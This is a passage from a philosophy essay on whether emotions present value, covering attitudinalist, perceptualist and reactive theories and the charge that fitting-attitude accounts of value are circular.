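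This weakens one of the main reasons for putting value in the content, that it explains how the same low social standing can provoke either anger or sadness. An attitudinalist can instead say that anger and sadness are different attitudes to the same thing, each with its own standard.

The way people ordinarily talk about emotions seems to support the attitudinalist. People say that Sharon's aloofness amuses Franz and angers Jennifer, as if both emotions were about exactly the same thing. Maurice has heard Barbara's excellent joke so many times that it no longer amuses him, but he still insists that it is very funny. Deonna and Teroni conclude that his attitude has changed and the content has not. They also point out that evaluative content is not enough to make a state an emotion, since someone can wonder whether a dog is dangerous, or imagine that it is, without being afraid. A theory therefore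 has to distinguish emotions from other attitudes anyway, and once it does, it may not need evaluative content.

### The body's readiness to act

Attitudinalists still have to explain what kind of attitude fear or anger is. Deonna and Teroni answer that it is a felt bodily readiness to act, the view Mitchell criticised. In anger people feel ready to retaliate, and in shame to escape the gaze of others. In sadness the body goes weak, because the person is thinking about something they can no longer interact with.

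Suppose a dog growls at Leila. She feels her body getting ready to forestall what the dog might do, whether by running, freezing or striking first. This readiness is correct only if the dog could harm her. So her fear is correct if and only if the dog is dangerous, although danger is not part of the content of her fear. Deonna and Teroni add that to feel this readiness towards the dog is to experience the dog as dangerous.

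With that addition, they accept something very close to the constitution claim. They agree with Montague that a feeling makes the dog appear dangerous to Leila, but disagree about what the feeling is and whether danger belongs to the content. The second disagreement may be partly verbal, since Montague counts everything a person is aware of in having an experience as content. An argument for attitudinalism therefore need not be an argument against the view that feeling presents value.

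Milona, in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, doubts that felt readiness could present value. If Leila feels herself shrinking from the dog, she is aware of the dog and of shrinking. Even if shrinking is always the correct response to danger, it doesn't follow that she experiences the danger. Deonna and Teroni appeal to a comparison by the psychologist Nico Frijda, who wrote that when people attend to the feeling of pointing, it turns into the feeling of a stretched finger. Milona replies that these people would still feel that they were indicating something. If fear is like pointing, attending to fear should reveal something evaluative as well as tense muscles.

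Mitchell objects that we cannot distinguish regret from grief by felt readiness. Anna, for example, may also regret not visiting her friend in the last month. She can undo neither the death nor the missed visit, so neither emotion prepares her body for much. Both may feel heavy and idle. Yet her grief is correct if the death is a loss, and her regret is correct if she should have gone. If the bodily stance determined an emotion's standard of correctness, two emotions with the same stance would have the same standard. Deonna and Teroni suggest in a note that the idea of a bodily stance might extend to activities of attention. In grief Anna attends to what she has lost, and in regret she attends to what she should have done, but the difference is mainly in the content of her attention.

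Both objections are to the body's role, which an attitudinalist can give up. Fear could have a basic felt character of representing-as-dangerous, as Kriegel suggests in his later work, and regret and grief could each have a felt character of their own. Milona thinks attitudinalists should take this option if they want emotions to make value manifest. Doing so would keep the constitution claim but lose Deonna and Teroni's explanation of how a feeling comes to have a standard of correctness.

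### How perceptualists keep value in the content

Goldie thought that fearing something differs from merely thinking it dangerous in more than attitude. Before he slipped on some ice, he thought of it as dangerous, and afterwards he felt fear towards it. He held that what he was thinking had changed too, perhaps in a way he couldn't put into words. Deonna and Teroni accept that fear can lead people to think new things about ice, and that the fear and its object seem to form a single experience. But they deny that this unity counts against their view, because mayonnaise is also uniform although it has separate ingredients. This is a fair reply, since introspection may well not reveal how many factors contribute to an experience.

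Perceptualists have a better answer to the everyday examples. In *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, Rossi and Tappolet (2020) argue that Deonna and Teroni have not shown that value is absent from an emotion's content. According to Milona, they reply by distinguishing what an emotion is about from its whole content. Jennifer's anger and Franz's amusement are both about Sharon's aloofness, but the anger may also represent it as offensive and the amusement as funny. Assuming that the two emotions share their entire content therefore presupposes that perceptualism is false.

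Rossi and Tappolet also question the comparison with belief. Redness is part of the content of an experience of red, but it also makes the experience correct and distinguishes it from an experience of blue. So a property can set the standard of correctness for a mental state and be part of its content. Milona thinks attitudinalists can resist this example. If seeing red is an attitude with its own formal object, then so is seeing each particular shade of red, and formal objects no longer reveal much about kinds of attitude.

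Milona therefore distinguishes two things that attitudinalists conflate, the way an emotion represents its content and the value it represents. Belief represents its content as true, whereas perception represents its content as present. Milona proposes that emotions also represent their content as present, so Leila's fear represents the dangerous dog as present. On this view, presence belongs to the attitude, which all emotions share with perception, and danger belongs to the content. Whether her fear is correct depends on both.

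This proposal explains Maurice's case well. Suppose Kunal sees Melinda's red car and then goes for a bike ride with her. He no longer sees the car, but he still believes it is red. Nobody would conclude that his earlier experience did not represent it as red. Similarly, Maurice may once have represented the joke as funny both by being amused and by believing it was funny, and may now do so only by believing it. The word "anger" could also name an attitude together with part of its content, as "disbelief" names a belief that something is not the case.

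The idea that emotions represent things as present is less convincing. Milona can explain why someone is afraid now of losing their job next year, since the threat already exists. But no danger is present when a reader fears for a character in a novel. Milona's preferred answer is that such emotions systematically misrepresent value, which is a serious drawback of fitting them to the model of perception.

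Rossi and Tappolet also present attitudinalists with a dilemma, which Grzankowski quotes. If an emotion is correct because it corresponds to how things are, attitudinalism seems to collapse into perceptualism. If it is correct because there are reasons for it, attitudinalists can't explain why the formal object determines whether it is correct. Grzankowski answers the first half with an example. Taking an umbrella when it rains is appropriate but does not represent anything as prudent, so a thing can be appropriate without representing anything. For the second half, Grzankowski mentions the option of treating fittingness as basic, which would also suit attitudinalists who hope to avoid circularity by keeping value out of the content.

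### Four doubts about the word "presented"

Critics have also argued that emotions don't present value at all, or at least not as vision presents colour. Some of their objections challenge only the comparison with perception, while others challenge the constitution claim.

If Leila describes her fear of a dog, she will mention its teeth, but also wanting to get away. So emotion does not seem to be transparent in the way vision is. Deonna and Teroni hold that fear is better described as a felt attitude towards something, and that danger does not manifest itself in fear the way redness does in vision. Mitchell also denies that emotion is transparent.

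This difference does not affect the constitution claim. If Leila's feeling makes the dog appear dangerous to her, it can do so whether or not she also notices the feeling. Montague holds that people are always aware of the feeling as a secondary object. There would be a problem if Leila found only facts about herself when she attended to her fear, but she would surely mention the dog as well. The difference poses little problem for perceptualists either, since they can say that the bodily feelings in fear represent the body and that a further feeling represents the danger.

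The objection from reasons is more serious. Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, distinguishes three things someone might want to know when asking why Sam is angry about Sally's remark. The first is what caused the anger, which may be that Sam had too much to drink. The second is Sam's motivating reason, the feature of the remark in light of which Sam is angry. The third is what justifies the anger. We can ask what causes a person to see a tomato as red, but it makes no sense to ask for their motivating reasons or justification for seeing it that way.

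Deonna and Teroni use this contrast against perceptualism, but Müller argues that it also counts against their own view. It is just as odd to ask for someone's reasons for noticing, detecting or becoming aware of something. If anger were a way of becoming aware of offensiveness, it should be equally odd to ask Sam for his reasons for being angry. This objection does apply to the constitution claim, at least when its defenders say that the feeling makes people aware of value. Milona replies that, strictly speaking, nobody is ever angry for a reason, and that people talk as if they were because emotions are sensitive to beliefs and choices, for which there are reasons. Milona admits that this conflicts with how people ordinarily talk. It would also undermine the idea that people can defend their anger, which was one of the attractions of evaluative content.

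Berit Brogaard and Elijah Chudnoff raise a different doubt. When people see mail in their mailbox, they have a sense of being shown what makes it true that there is mail there. Brogaard and Chudnoff argue that emotions lack this sense. Leila sees the dog's teeth and hears its growl, but her fear does not seem to show her either. A defender of Montague would have to say that her fear shows her the danger, as something beyond these features.

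Even if Brogaard and Chudnoff are right, Leila's fear could still make the dog seem dangerous. So their objection doesn't refute the constitution claim, although "presented" would then mean little more than "made to seem". The objection is a bigger problem for the best contrast argument for Montague's view, which described Ben's amusement as an awareness of the pun's funniness. Chudnoff provided the model for this description, but he would not apply it to amusement.

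Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, asks what sort of perceiving an emotion could be. It can't be sight, hearing or any of the other three senses, because people who are blind and deaf can be afraid, and fear doesn't feel like a visual or auditory experience. Fear is also usually caused by a thought or a perception, whereas the sight of a red apple is normally caused by the apple. These points concern only how closely emotion resembles perception, and most perceptualists accept them, saying that people perceive value by feeling it.

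Whiting rejects this answer too, with an objection that directly threatens the constitution claim. The edgy sensation that a frightened person feels in the guts and limbs does not seem to include a dangerous object, and the irritable feeling in anger does not seem to include an offence. When someone feels smug about a house they built, Whiting thinks that the smugness combines the realisation that they built it with a pleasure that the realisation arouses, and that the pleasure alone is not about anything, even though the smugness seems to be about the house. Whiting also argues that a conscious feeling is just as it appears, so it can't have a content hidden from the person who feels it. If Whiting is right, feelings can accompany or follow an evaluation, but they can't present value.

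Whiting assumes that the edgy sensation is all there is to the feeling of fear. Milona suggests that edginess combines an experience of danger with a feeling of readiness to flee or fight. Milona also describes someone who fears losing their job but feels no edginess, because they know they can do nothing about it at the moment. This person still seems to feel afraid. Whiting could reply that they are only having a worrying thought. The disagreement then becomes the familiar one about whether any feeling remains when we set aside bodily sensations and thoughts. Whiting hasn't refuted the constitution claim, but its defenders can't treat it as an obvious fact about experience when careful opponents report no such experience.

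### Whether value comes before the emotion

The point about reasons also supports a rival account, the reactive theory. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, uses the fear of a tiger to compare it with two others. Perceptualists hold that to fear the tiger is to experience it as dangerous. Attitudinalists hold that it is to have an attitude that is correct if and only if the tiger is dangerous. Reactive theorists hold that fear is an attitude we have in reaction to the tiger's apparent danger, so the tiger must appear dangerous before anyone can fear it. Massin argues that only the reactive theory lets us say that we fear the tiger for the reason that it is dangerous. The other theories imply that our reason is something like its sharp teeth.

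Müller (2021), in *In Defense of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, defends a similar position. The argument, which Müller also sets out in the 2017 paper, goes roughly as follows:

1. It makes no sense to say that Nadia is angry about Owen's remark, but not because it seems at all offensive to her. So to be angry about the remark is to respond to its apparent offensiveness.
2. To respond to something as a reason, a person must already be aware of it. For example, Nadia must see that the sky is grey before she can conclude for that reason that it will rain.
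3. So Nadia's awareness of the offensiveness, or of what seems to be offensiveness, comes before her anger.
4. She can't apprehend what she has already apprehended, so her anger does not apprehend the offensiveness.

One might object that people often give reasons for their emotions that don't mention value. Mary, for example, may say she is afraid of a dog because it is aggressive and has sharp teeth. Müller answers that these features explain her fear only because they make the dog dangerous. Someone who wanted a guard dog might be pleased about the same teeth. Müller also compares emotions with actions such as thanking. We can make sense of thanking someone only as a response to an apparent benefit, and according to Müller we can make sense of fear only as a response to apparent danger.

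According to Müller, Mitchell objects to this view because nobody has a satisfactory account of the earlier awareness. The most promising candidate is a perception of value before the emotion, but people often can't find one in their experience. If a car suddenly comes at a pedestrian about to cross the road, the terror seems immediate, with no earlier perception of a threat. Mitchell also thinks that an emotional experience can itself make the emotion make sense to the person who has it, and that reports such as "she is afraid because it is dangerous" don't settle which theory is right.

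Müller replies that the terror may follow too quickly for the pedestrian to notice what came before. Afterwards, the pedestrian can imagine the car moving more slowly or appearing further away, and see which changes affect the fear. This shows that the terror was sensitive to the features that made the car dangerous. It doesn't establish that the pedestrian was responding to the car as a threat, because we would expect the same result if the terror had been the pedestrian's first awareness of the threat. Müller's appeal to people's reports is stronger, because a theory of people's reasons for their emotions has to take seriously the reasons they give.

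The last step of Müller's argument is the weakest. Someone who has heard an ambulance can then see it, and so become aware of it in another way. Montague can say that Anna likewise becomes aware of a value first through her judgement and then in another way through her grief. So an emotion can present a value even if the person was already aware of it.

The pedestrian is a harder case for Mitchell, because there is no earlier judgement to provide the reason. Mitchell holds that people experience value as motivating their attitude. If the pedestrian first becomes aware of the threat through terror, the threat has to motivate the same terror that reveals it. Mitchell would then need to deny that people must be aware of a reason before they respond to it, which is hard to deny about reasons in general.

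If awareness of value always precedes emotion, the consequences depend on what that awareness is like. One candidate, which Müller takes seriously, is what some early phenomenologists called *Wertfühlen*, or feeling value. This is a felt acquaintance with value that is not yet an emotion, and people may express it by exclaiming "How vulgar!" If the earlier awareness is of this kind, value still appears through a feeling, but the emotion's felt character does not make it appear, so the constitution claim is false as it stands. Massin counts Scheler among the early defenders of the reactive theory, so perceptualists are not alone in holding that a landscape itself looks sublime. If the earlier awareness is instead an unfelt appraisal, feeling has no part in making value appear.

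### Emotion without representation

Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, argues that emotions don't represent anything. Nadia can't be angry about Owen's remark unless she has heard it, remembers it or is aware of it in some other way. Pál-Wallin suggests that this awareness directs her anger at the remark, so the anger itself need not represent it. Beliefs, perceptions and imaginings can also represent things as offensive or dangerous, so there is no need to suppose that emotions do too.

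Pál-Wallin acknowledges that part of this case is tentative. The fact that other states can represent value does not show that emotions don't. Touch and vision, for example, both represent shape. Evaluative content in an emotion would be redundant only if some other state had always represented the value already, which Mitchell and Müller dispute.

On Pál-Wallin's own view, emotions are felt ways of engaging with things, through which people express what they care about. Whether an emotion is fitting therefore depends on everything the person values. Anna's grief and Boris's delight at the same death could then both be fitting, as they could on Cain Todd's view. Pál-Wallin also argues that even if fear includes an accurate representation of danger, the fear as a whole may not be fitting, since the representation is only part of it. This is a reasonable point about fittingness, but a defender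 of the constitution claim can accept it, because Boris's delight might make the death appear good to him whatever determines whether the delight is fitting.

### An empirical test

Grzankowski thinks that the dispute between the content view and the attitude view may be heading for a stalemate. Attitudinalists point out that Leila fears the dog and does not fear that the dog is dangerous. Defenders of evaluative content can agree, because they hold that fearing the dog consists in representing it as dangerous in some other way, such as perceiving it as dangerous. The two sides may then seem to disagree only about how to hyphenate "represents as dangerous".

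Grzankowski argues that the two views really do differ, because the content view implies that the mind contains a representation of value. A gear in a watch moves with the minute hand, but it doesn't represent the hand's position. By contrast, a desert ant of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* keeps a running total of its distance and direction from the nest. If an experimenter moves the ant, it runs to where the nest should be and then searches in widening loops until it finds the nest. A natural explanation is that something in the ant stands for home even when home is absent, and that the ant uses it to guide the search.

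If emotions represent value, there should be a representation of danger or offensiveness that various mental processes can use, even when nothing dangerous or offensive is in view. If danger is only a way of representing a dog, it is more like an operation that the mind performs on its representation of the dog, and other processes can't retrieve it for later use. Grzankowski doesn't design an experiment to test this, but cites work on visual memory as an example of the method. Schneegans and Bays (2017) found that when they interfered with people's information about location, those people also lost track of which colours went with which orientations. This suggested that the mind links colour and orientation only through location.

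A positive result about emotion would be hard to interpret, because people who fear a dog usually also believe that it is dangerous, and the representation of danger might belong to the belief. Researchers would need cases in which emotion and belief conflict, such as the frightened visitor on the platform over the Grand Canyon. If the visitor's memory or planning still used information that the platform was dangerous, that would be some evidence for the content view. It would not show that the visitor's feeling made the platform appear dangerous, since an unfelt representation of danger could have the same effects and also cause the feeling.

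## The charge of circularity

Some philosophers who think that emotions represent value also hope to explain value in terms of emotion. Critics object that doing both is circular. On a fitting-attitude account, for a thing to have a value is for a certain attitude towards it to be fitting, so a pun is funny if it merits amusement. But if amusement is the experience in which things appear funny, we seem to need to understand funniness before we can say what amusement is.

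### How the circle arises

Philosophers usually trace the fitting-attitude account to Brentano, who thought that the good is whatever it is correct to love. Its appeal is easiest to see with jokes. Daniel Jacobson, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, contrasts it with two rivals. A robust realist thinks jokes are funny independently of anyone's response, just as tennis balls are round. A dispositionalist thinks a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions. Fitting-attitude theorists agree with the dispositionalist that funniness is response-dependent, meaning that nobody could say what it is without mentioning a human response. But they agree with the realist that a joke can amuse nearly everyone and still not be funny.

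Critics derive the circle from three premises:

1. A joke is funny if and only if amusement at it is fitting.
2. Amusement is an experience that presents its object as funny.
3. Such an experience is fitting if and only if its object is funny.

Take the pun that Ben understood a minute before it amused him. By 2 and 3, amusement at the pun is fitting if and only if the pun is funny. If we substitute this into 1, we learn only that the pun is funny if and only if it is funny.

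Nothing here is false, and even a robust realist can accept that amusement fits exactly the jokes that are funny. The trouble arises when fitting-attitude theorists use premise 1 to explain value. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Christopher Howard explains that many of them think things have value because attitudes towards them are fitting. Premises 2 and 3 suggest instead that amusement is fitting because the joke is funny, so if both explanations were right, the pun would be funny because it is funny.

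The derivation needs all three premises. A robust realist can reject the first, at least as an explanation, and treat amusement as a way of detecting funniness. Someone who thinks amusement is only a pleasant urge to laugh will reject the second, and then the third doesn't apply to amusement. One can also reject the third by tying fittingness to something other than accuracy. Adam Smith, on one reading, thought a sentiment is proper if an impartial and well-informed spectator would endorse it. Ben's amusement could meet that standard without anyone first having to say whether the pun is funny.

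But fitting-attitude theorists have a good reason to want the third premise. Roger Crisp imagines a demon who threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat gives you a reason to desire the mud, but it doesn't make the mud desirable. So the theorist needs a kind of fittingness that threats can't affect, and accuracy is an obvious candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Justin D'Arms and Jacobson propose such a solution, on which an emotion presents its object as having evaluative features and is unfitting if the object lacks them.

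Howard warns that this solution may make fitting-attitude accounts circular. D'Arms and Jacobson might respond with their own example of envy, which they say presents a rival as having a desirable possession. That description doesn't mention being enviable, so the account isn't immediately circular. But "desirable" is also an evaluative word, so someone who wants to explain all value through emotion would still have to explain desirability.

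### Concepts, values and feelings

The charge of circularity covers three problems, and solving one of them may not help with the others.

One problem is about concepts. Suppose we say that people come to understand the word "funny" by learning to think of some things as meriting amusement. This explanation doesn't help if they can't understand what amusement is without already understanding "funny". Premises 1 and 2 are enough to cause this problem, whatever makes amusement fitting. W. D. Ross raised it in 1939 against A. C. Ewing, who explained goodness through attitudes such as admiration. Ross thought that to admire something is partly to think it good, so Ewing was in effect defining a good thing as one worthy of being thought good. Ewing replied that admiration need only involve thoughts about the features that make its object good. Someone who admires a rescuer, for example, may be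 thinking only that she jumped into a freezing river to reach a child.

Another problem concerns value itself, not people's concepts of it. Even if amusement doesn't present anything as funny, the fitting-attitude theorist may be wrong about what makes the pun funny. Orsi and Garcia, in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, argue that value and fittingness have different explanations. Whether amusement fits the pun depends partly on what amusement is like, while the pun's funniness seems to depend on its double meaning and its timing. A fitting-attitude theorist can reply that a double meaning would not make anything funny if there were no such thing as amusement. That is plausible for puns, but it is harder to believe that a toothache is bad only because of what our attitudes to it are like.

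The constitution claim also needs to explain what determines which property a feeling presents. If Ben's amusement makes the pun appear funny, as defenders of the claim say, why does the feeling present funniness and not, say, cleverness? It would be circular to answer that funniness is whatever merits this feeling, and that this feeling is the one that presents things as funny. Taylor's account of bodily feelings in emotion, in *Affective Perception* (2010), illustrates the difficulty. According to Taylor, we can't fully describe how the body feels in such an emotion without mentioning the property that affects it, and we can't say which property that is without mentioning how the body feels. Taylor compares this with touch, in which a feeling in the fingertips is also a feeling of the thing they are touching. The comparison makes it easier to believe that the feeling and the property go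 together, but it doesn't tell us which explains the other, so Taylor's view supports only the weaker claim that they are inseparable.

An account can avoid one of these problems and still face the others. Suppose a philosopher thinks that funniness is a kind of incongruity, which jokes would have even if nobody laughed. This account of what funniness is isn't circular. But amusement might still be the only way to acquire the concept of funniness, and the philosopher would still have to explain why amusement presents incongruity.

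### Two constraints on the account

In *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, Deonna and Teroni concentrate on concepts. They ask how a person could build a concept such as offensiveness out of an understanding of anger and of what it is for anger to be fitting. They argue that the concept of anger must not presuppose the concept of offensiveness (the non-circularity constraint), but must be close enough to offensiveness to shed light on it (the groundedness constraint).

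Perceptualists seem to satisfy the first constraint easily by saying that emotions represent value non-conceptually, as a person can see a shade of red without having a concept for it. This explains how a toddler can be angry without having the concept of offensiveness. Deonna and Teroni reply that this is beside the point, because the account needs the concept of anger and not just anger itself. They ask how someone could form that concept from their own experience. If anger is transparent, as many philosophers think vision is, an angry person who tries to describe it will find only an offensive remark. The concept of anger will then be the concept of an experience of something offensive, so the account will still be circular.

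The argument works against anyone who takes the comparison with vision that far. It is less effective against Mitchell, who denies that emotions are transparent. On his view, Nadia could form a concept of indignation from her own disapproval. Deonna and Teroni also claim only to have shown that perceptualism doesn't combine with a fitting-attitude account of concepts, not to have refuted it.

They consider two theories that describe the content of emotions differently. Robert Roberts thinks that emotions represent situations as satisfying or frustrating a person's concerns. On this view, Nadia's anger might represent Owen's remark as threatening her concern for honour. This satisfies the groundedness constraint, since it makes sense to build the concept of an offence out of threats to something one cares about. But if we describe the concern as one for redressing offences, the account is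 circular. If we describe it as a concern for honour, we avoid that circle by using another evaluative concept that does not depend on anger, and honour then needs the explanation that offensiveness needed before.

Jesse Prinz's account has the opposite problem. He thinks anger is a feeling of bodily changes caused by offensive things. People can understand what a pounding heart feels like without having the concept of offensiveness, so this account isn't circular. But a pounding heart doesn't fit or fail to fit an insult. Nadia could get from the feeling at most the concept of whatever causes it. That would give us a dispositional account of offensiveness, which Prinz accepts, rather than a fitting-attitude account.

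### Value that doesn't depend on emotion

The simplest reply is to give up the fitting-attitude account. On this view, the pun's funniness explains why amusement is fitting, since amusement represents the pun accurately. The reply agrees with what most people would say about pleasure, that we want it because it is good. It also deals well with Krister Bykvist's case of a world that contains some happy egrets but never contains anyone who could value anything. The egrets' pleasure still seems good. Fitting-attitude theorists can answer that it is fitting for us, in our world, to value that pleasure, but the realist doesn't need to appeal to us.

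The main drawback of explaining fittingness by value, as Howard explains, is a long list of basic facts about value. If being admirable explains why admiration is fitting, being shameful explains why shame is fitting, and nothing further explains either value, then each kind of value is basic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Howard adds that there may even have to be as many kinds of fittingness as there are kinds of value. A fitting-attitude theorist, by contrast, can use a single relation of fittingness for every kind of value.

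Realists could shorten the list by finding a feature that all funny things share, such as incongruity. But many incongruous things aren't funny, and it is hard to correct the theory without using amusement as the test of what is funny. The difficulty is clearer with shame, since it is doubtful whether anything could be shameful in a world where no one felt shame. So independence from emotion is more plausible for general values such as goodness than for values named after emotions.

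Montague loses little by accepting this reply. The constitution claim concerns how the pun comes to appear funny, and a realist can agree that it appears funny through Ben's amusement. But the realist hasn't explained why the feeling of amusement presents funniness. One possible answer is that funny things usually cause amusement. But then the usual cause would determine what the feeling presents, and the same feeling could have presented something else if its usual cause had been different. Montague can't accept that, because she thinks the felt character itself determines what the feeling presents.

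### Explaining value and emotion together

Other philosophers accept the circle but deny that it does any harm. John McDowell and David Wiggins hold a no-priority view, on which neither funniness nor amusement comes first and we have to understand each through the other. McDowell calls them siblings. Unlike the realist, McDowell and Wiggins think value depends on human responses. But they don't try, as most fitting-attitude theorists do, to explain value in terms that someone without evaluative concepts could understand.

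A circular account can still be informative. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, give the example of defining courage as a disposition to act courageously. The definition won't help anyone who has never heard of courage, but it does identify courage as a disposition to behave in a certain way. Jacobson finds a no-priority view plausible for resentment and wrongness. Resentment may be a special kind of anger, restricted to what people take to be wrong, and wrongness may be what merits resentment. This account shows how wrongness is connected with anger, which helps explain why judging an act wrong tends to move people.

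Jacobson doubts that we learn anything similar about jokes. If funniness is what merits amusement, and amusement is finding something funny, the account seems too circular to be useful. Goodness and approval raise the same problem, since it is hard to say what approving of something is, other than thinking it good with some positive feeling. Howard adds that the no-priority view leaves the connection between value and fittingness unexplained, whereas a fitting-attitude theorist can explain it by saying that value consists in fittingness.

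Rossi and Tappolet, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, accept all three premises of the derivation and admit that their own version is circular. They expect critics to call it an "uninterestingly little circle", and they reply that it is still interesting because it shows how people find out about value. To find out whether someone is admirable, we have nothing more fundamental to consult than our admiration, and nobody fully understands admiration without being able to feel it. This is a substantial claim, and a rationalist would deny it. But it is about how people know and think about value, not about what value is. About what value is, they are realists, and they say that admiration is appropriate because its object is admirable. So they hold a no-priority view only about concepts, and they take on the difficulties of treating value as independent.

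Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, defends McDowell differently. She complains that recent writers dismiss his view as circular without discussing the claim about meaning that supports it. McDowell claims that people can't understand a concept like shamefulness unless they have at least partly taken on the values and practices that give the concept its point. Yao uses this claim against D'Arms and Jacobson, who want first to describe the basic human emotions using psychology and then to explain the corresponding values. They say that anger appraises its object as an offence. But angry people also respond to wrongdoing, to having someone in their way, and to being in someone else's power. Yao argues that we have to rely on our own values to decide which of these anger is really about.

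If she is right, the search for a non-circular account of offensiveness was a mistake from the start. But her argument is more convincing for shame and anger, which vary with a culture's ideas of honour, than for fear of a large animal. Psychologists can probably describe that fear quite well without settling any ethical questions.

The no-priority view also fits awkwardly with the constitution claim, which explains the appearance of value by the feeling and so gives the feeling priority. If neither the feeling of amusement nor the appearance of funniness explains the other, the constitution claim is false. One can still say that we understand the words "funny" and "amusement" together. Montague should therefore accept the no-priority view, if at all, about concepts and not about experience.

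### Hostility in place of offensiveness

Deonna and Teroni break the circle by rejecting the second premise. On their attitudinalist view, anger is a felt readiness for hostility, and offensiveness is not part of its content. People can understand what it is to feel ready for hostility without having the concept of offensiveness. And the concept of a slight is plausibly connected to hostility, just as the concept of a loss is connected to no longer being able to talk to or do things with a person. So the view seems to satisfy both constraints.

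That deals only with the concept of anger, and they also need the concept of fitting anger. If fitting anger just means anger at what is offensive, the account is circular again. Their answer begins with particular cases. You are reading a novel on a park bench when a man sits down right beside you and starts a loud telephone conversation, apparently without noticing you. Your anger is fitting because it responds to his closeness, the noise and the interruption, and in this case the offence consists in those features. You can think of them as making anger fitting without thinking of them as an offence.

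A critic will ask what being jostled has in common with a political scandal abroad, since anger may be fitting at both. If the only answer is that both are offences, we need the concept of offensiveness after all. Deonna and Teroni answer that both merit hostility. They think that children first get angry when someone jostles them, and later extend their anger to long waits and eventually to distant events. Because anger prepares people specifically for hostility, there are limits to what it could fit. Fittingness differs in this respect from table manners, since nothing about forks explains why they go on the left.

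This is the most detailed non-circular account of a thick value, but it depends heavily on the word "hostility". A boxer waiting for the bell feels ready for active hostility towards his opponent, and this readiness suits the situation well, yet the opponent has done nothing offensive. Deonna and Teroni could reply that the boxer's readiness isn't the kind of hostility that anger involves. That seems true, but the obvious way to describe the difference is to say that angry hostility is hostility towards an offender.

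Amusement is an even harder case. Deonna and Teroni expect their account to cover it, but a pun doesn't prepare Ben to do much except laugh. Laughing also suits a tickle, which needn't be funny. If amusement is instead a readiness to attend, we have to say what is special about how an amused person attends to a pun, without saying that they attend to it as funny.

Deonna and Teroni's theory also faces some of the difficulty they found for perceptualists. On their view, Leila's felt readiness makes the dog appear dangerous to her, so that appearance is part of what she has to go on when she forms a concept of fear. But they need her to be able to form the concept from the felt readiness alone.

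### "Red" and "looks red"

Colour seems to show that this kind of circularity is harmless. Red things are, roughly, those that look red to normal people in daylight, and few people object to this definition, although the word "red" appears twice. Perhaps funny things are, in the same way, those that merit amusement.

In *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, Byrne and Hilbert argue that circularity is no objection to the view that being red is the same property as being disposed to look red, if the view is offered only as a claim about which property redness is. The claim isn't trivial either, since the parallel claim about being square is equally circular and most philosophers think it is false. But it would be a poor way to explain redness to someone who had no idea what it was, because that person wouldn't understand "looks red" either.

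The charge of circularity gets less support from language for emotion than for colour, because "looks red" contains the word "red", whereas "amused" doesn't contain "funny". English often forms value words from emotion words instead, as in "admirable" and "shameful". This removes one reason for thinking that people can't understand amusement without understanding funniness, though it doesn't prove that they can.

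Boghossian and Velleman raise a more serious problem. Suppose that to look red is to look disposed to look red. For a fire engine to look red rather than blue, it must then look disposed to look red rather than disposed to look blue. But this requires it to look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on without end, so it never looks one colour rather than another. They compare two unhelpful answers to the question of who Sam is. Sam could at least be "the father of Sam's children", but he couldn't be "the father of Sam's father", and they think that a colour experience whose content includes itself is impossible in the same way. In a note, they say that McDowell's account of finding things comical has the same defect.

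Ben's amusement presents the pun as meriting amusement and not grief. But if all we can say is that amusement is the experience that presents things as meriting amusement, and likewise for grief, we haven't said how the two differ.

Byrne and Hilbert reply that the regress about colour is only a series of longer and longer descriptions of one property. If redness is the disposition to look red, then anyone who sees the fire engine as red already sees it as having that disposition. They needn't think of it as a disposition, just as people who taste salt taste sodium chloride without having to think about sodium. Similarly, if funniness is the property of meriting amusement, Ben can be struck by the pun's funniness without having to think about what the pun merits.

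This answer seems good, and it makes the account of what funniness is coherent. But it assumes that the fire engine looks red, just as it assumes that Ben's amusement presents the pun as funny, without explaining why amusement presents that property. So it doesn't help with the circle that matters most for the constitution claim.

The comparison with colour also has problems. McDowell himself points out that a funny thing merits amusement and doesn't merely cause it, whereas nobody thinks that a blue surface merits an experience of blue. People also agree about colours far more than they do about jokes. Boghossian and Velleman point out that when you switch on a light, the colours in the room look as if they had been there all along, not as if you had just activated them. They conclude, in the spirit of Hume, that vision attributes to objects qualities that really belong to our visual field.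 Few defenders of value would welcome the same conclusion about value. A fitting-attitude theorist, for example, wants some deaths to be sad and not just to appear so.

### Identifying amusement by how it feels

Ben doesn't seem to need the concept of funniness to recognise his own amusement. He knows it by how it feels, as he knows a tickle. So perhaps a funny thing is one that merits this feeling, where "this" picks out the feeling directly rather than through what it presents. The reply suits the constitution claim well, because anyone who thinks that a feeling explains the appearance of value should accept the feeling as a starting point. It also stops the regress. Amusement and grief each present their objects as meriting that very feeling, and since the feelings differ, they present their objects as meriting different things.

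This is quite a promising answer to the problem about concepts. People can probably learn to recognise amusement in themselves before they can say what amuses them, and then learn to think that some jokes merit it and others don't. Jacobson notes, however, that philosophers have suggested ways to identify emotions independently of the corresponding values but have not fully worked any of them out.

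The difficulty starts with the idea that something can merit a feeling. A feather doesn't merit a tickle, and a tickle can't be fitting or unfitting. Deonna and Teroni make this point about any view on which emotions are raw feels, pleasant or unpleasant sensations that don't represent anything. If amusement were a raw feel, people could recognise it and still have no idea what it would be for a joke to merit it. The feeling would be too loosely connected to funniness to help explain it.

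So a defender has to say that amusement, unlike a tickle, presents its object as being a certain way. The defender can't simply say that it presents the object as funny, because funniness is what they were trying to explain. On this account, to be funny is to merit the feeling, so Ben's amusement must present the pun as meriting this very feeling.

The content that something merits amusement can be false, so it isn't completely empty. A patient who has breathed laughing gas may be amused by a ceiling lamp. The amusement presents the lamp as meriting amusement, but the lamp doesn't merit it. The content also goes beyond the fact that the patient is amused, since it concerns the lamp. But it barely specifies what the lamp would have to be like for the amusement to be correct.

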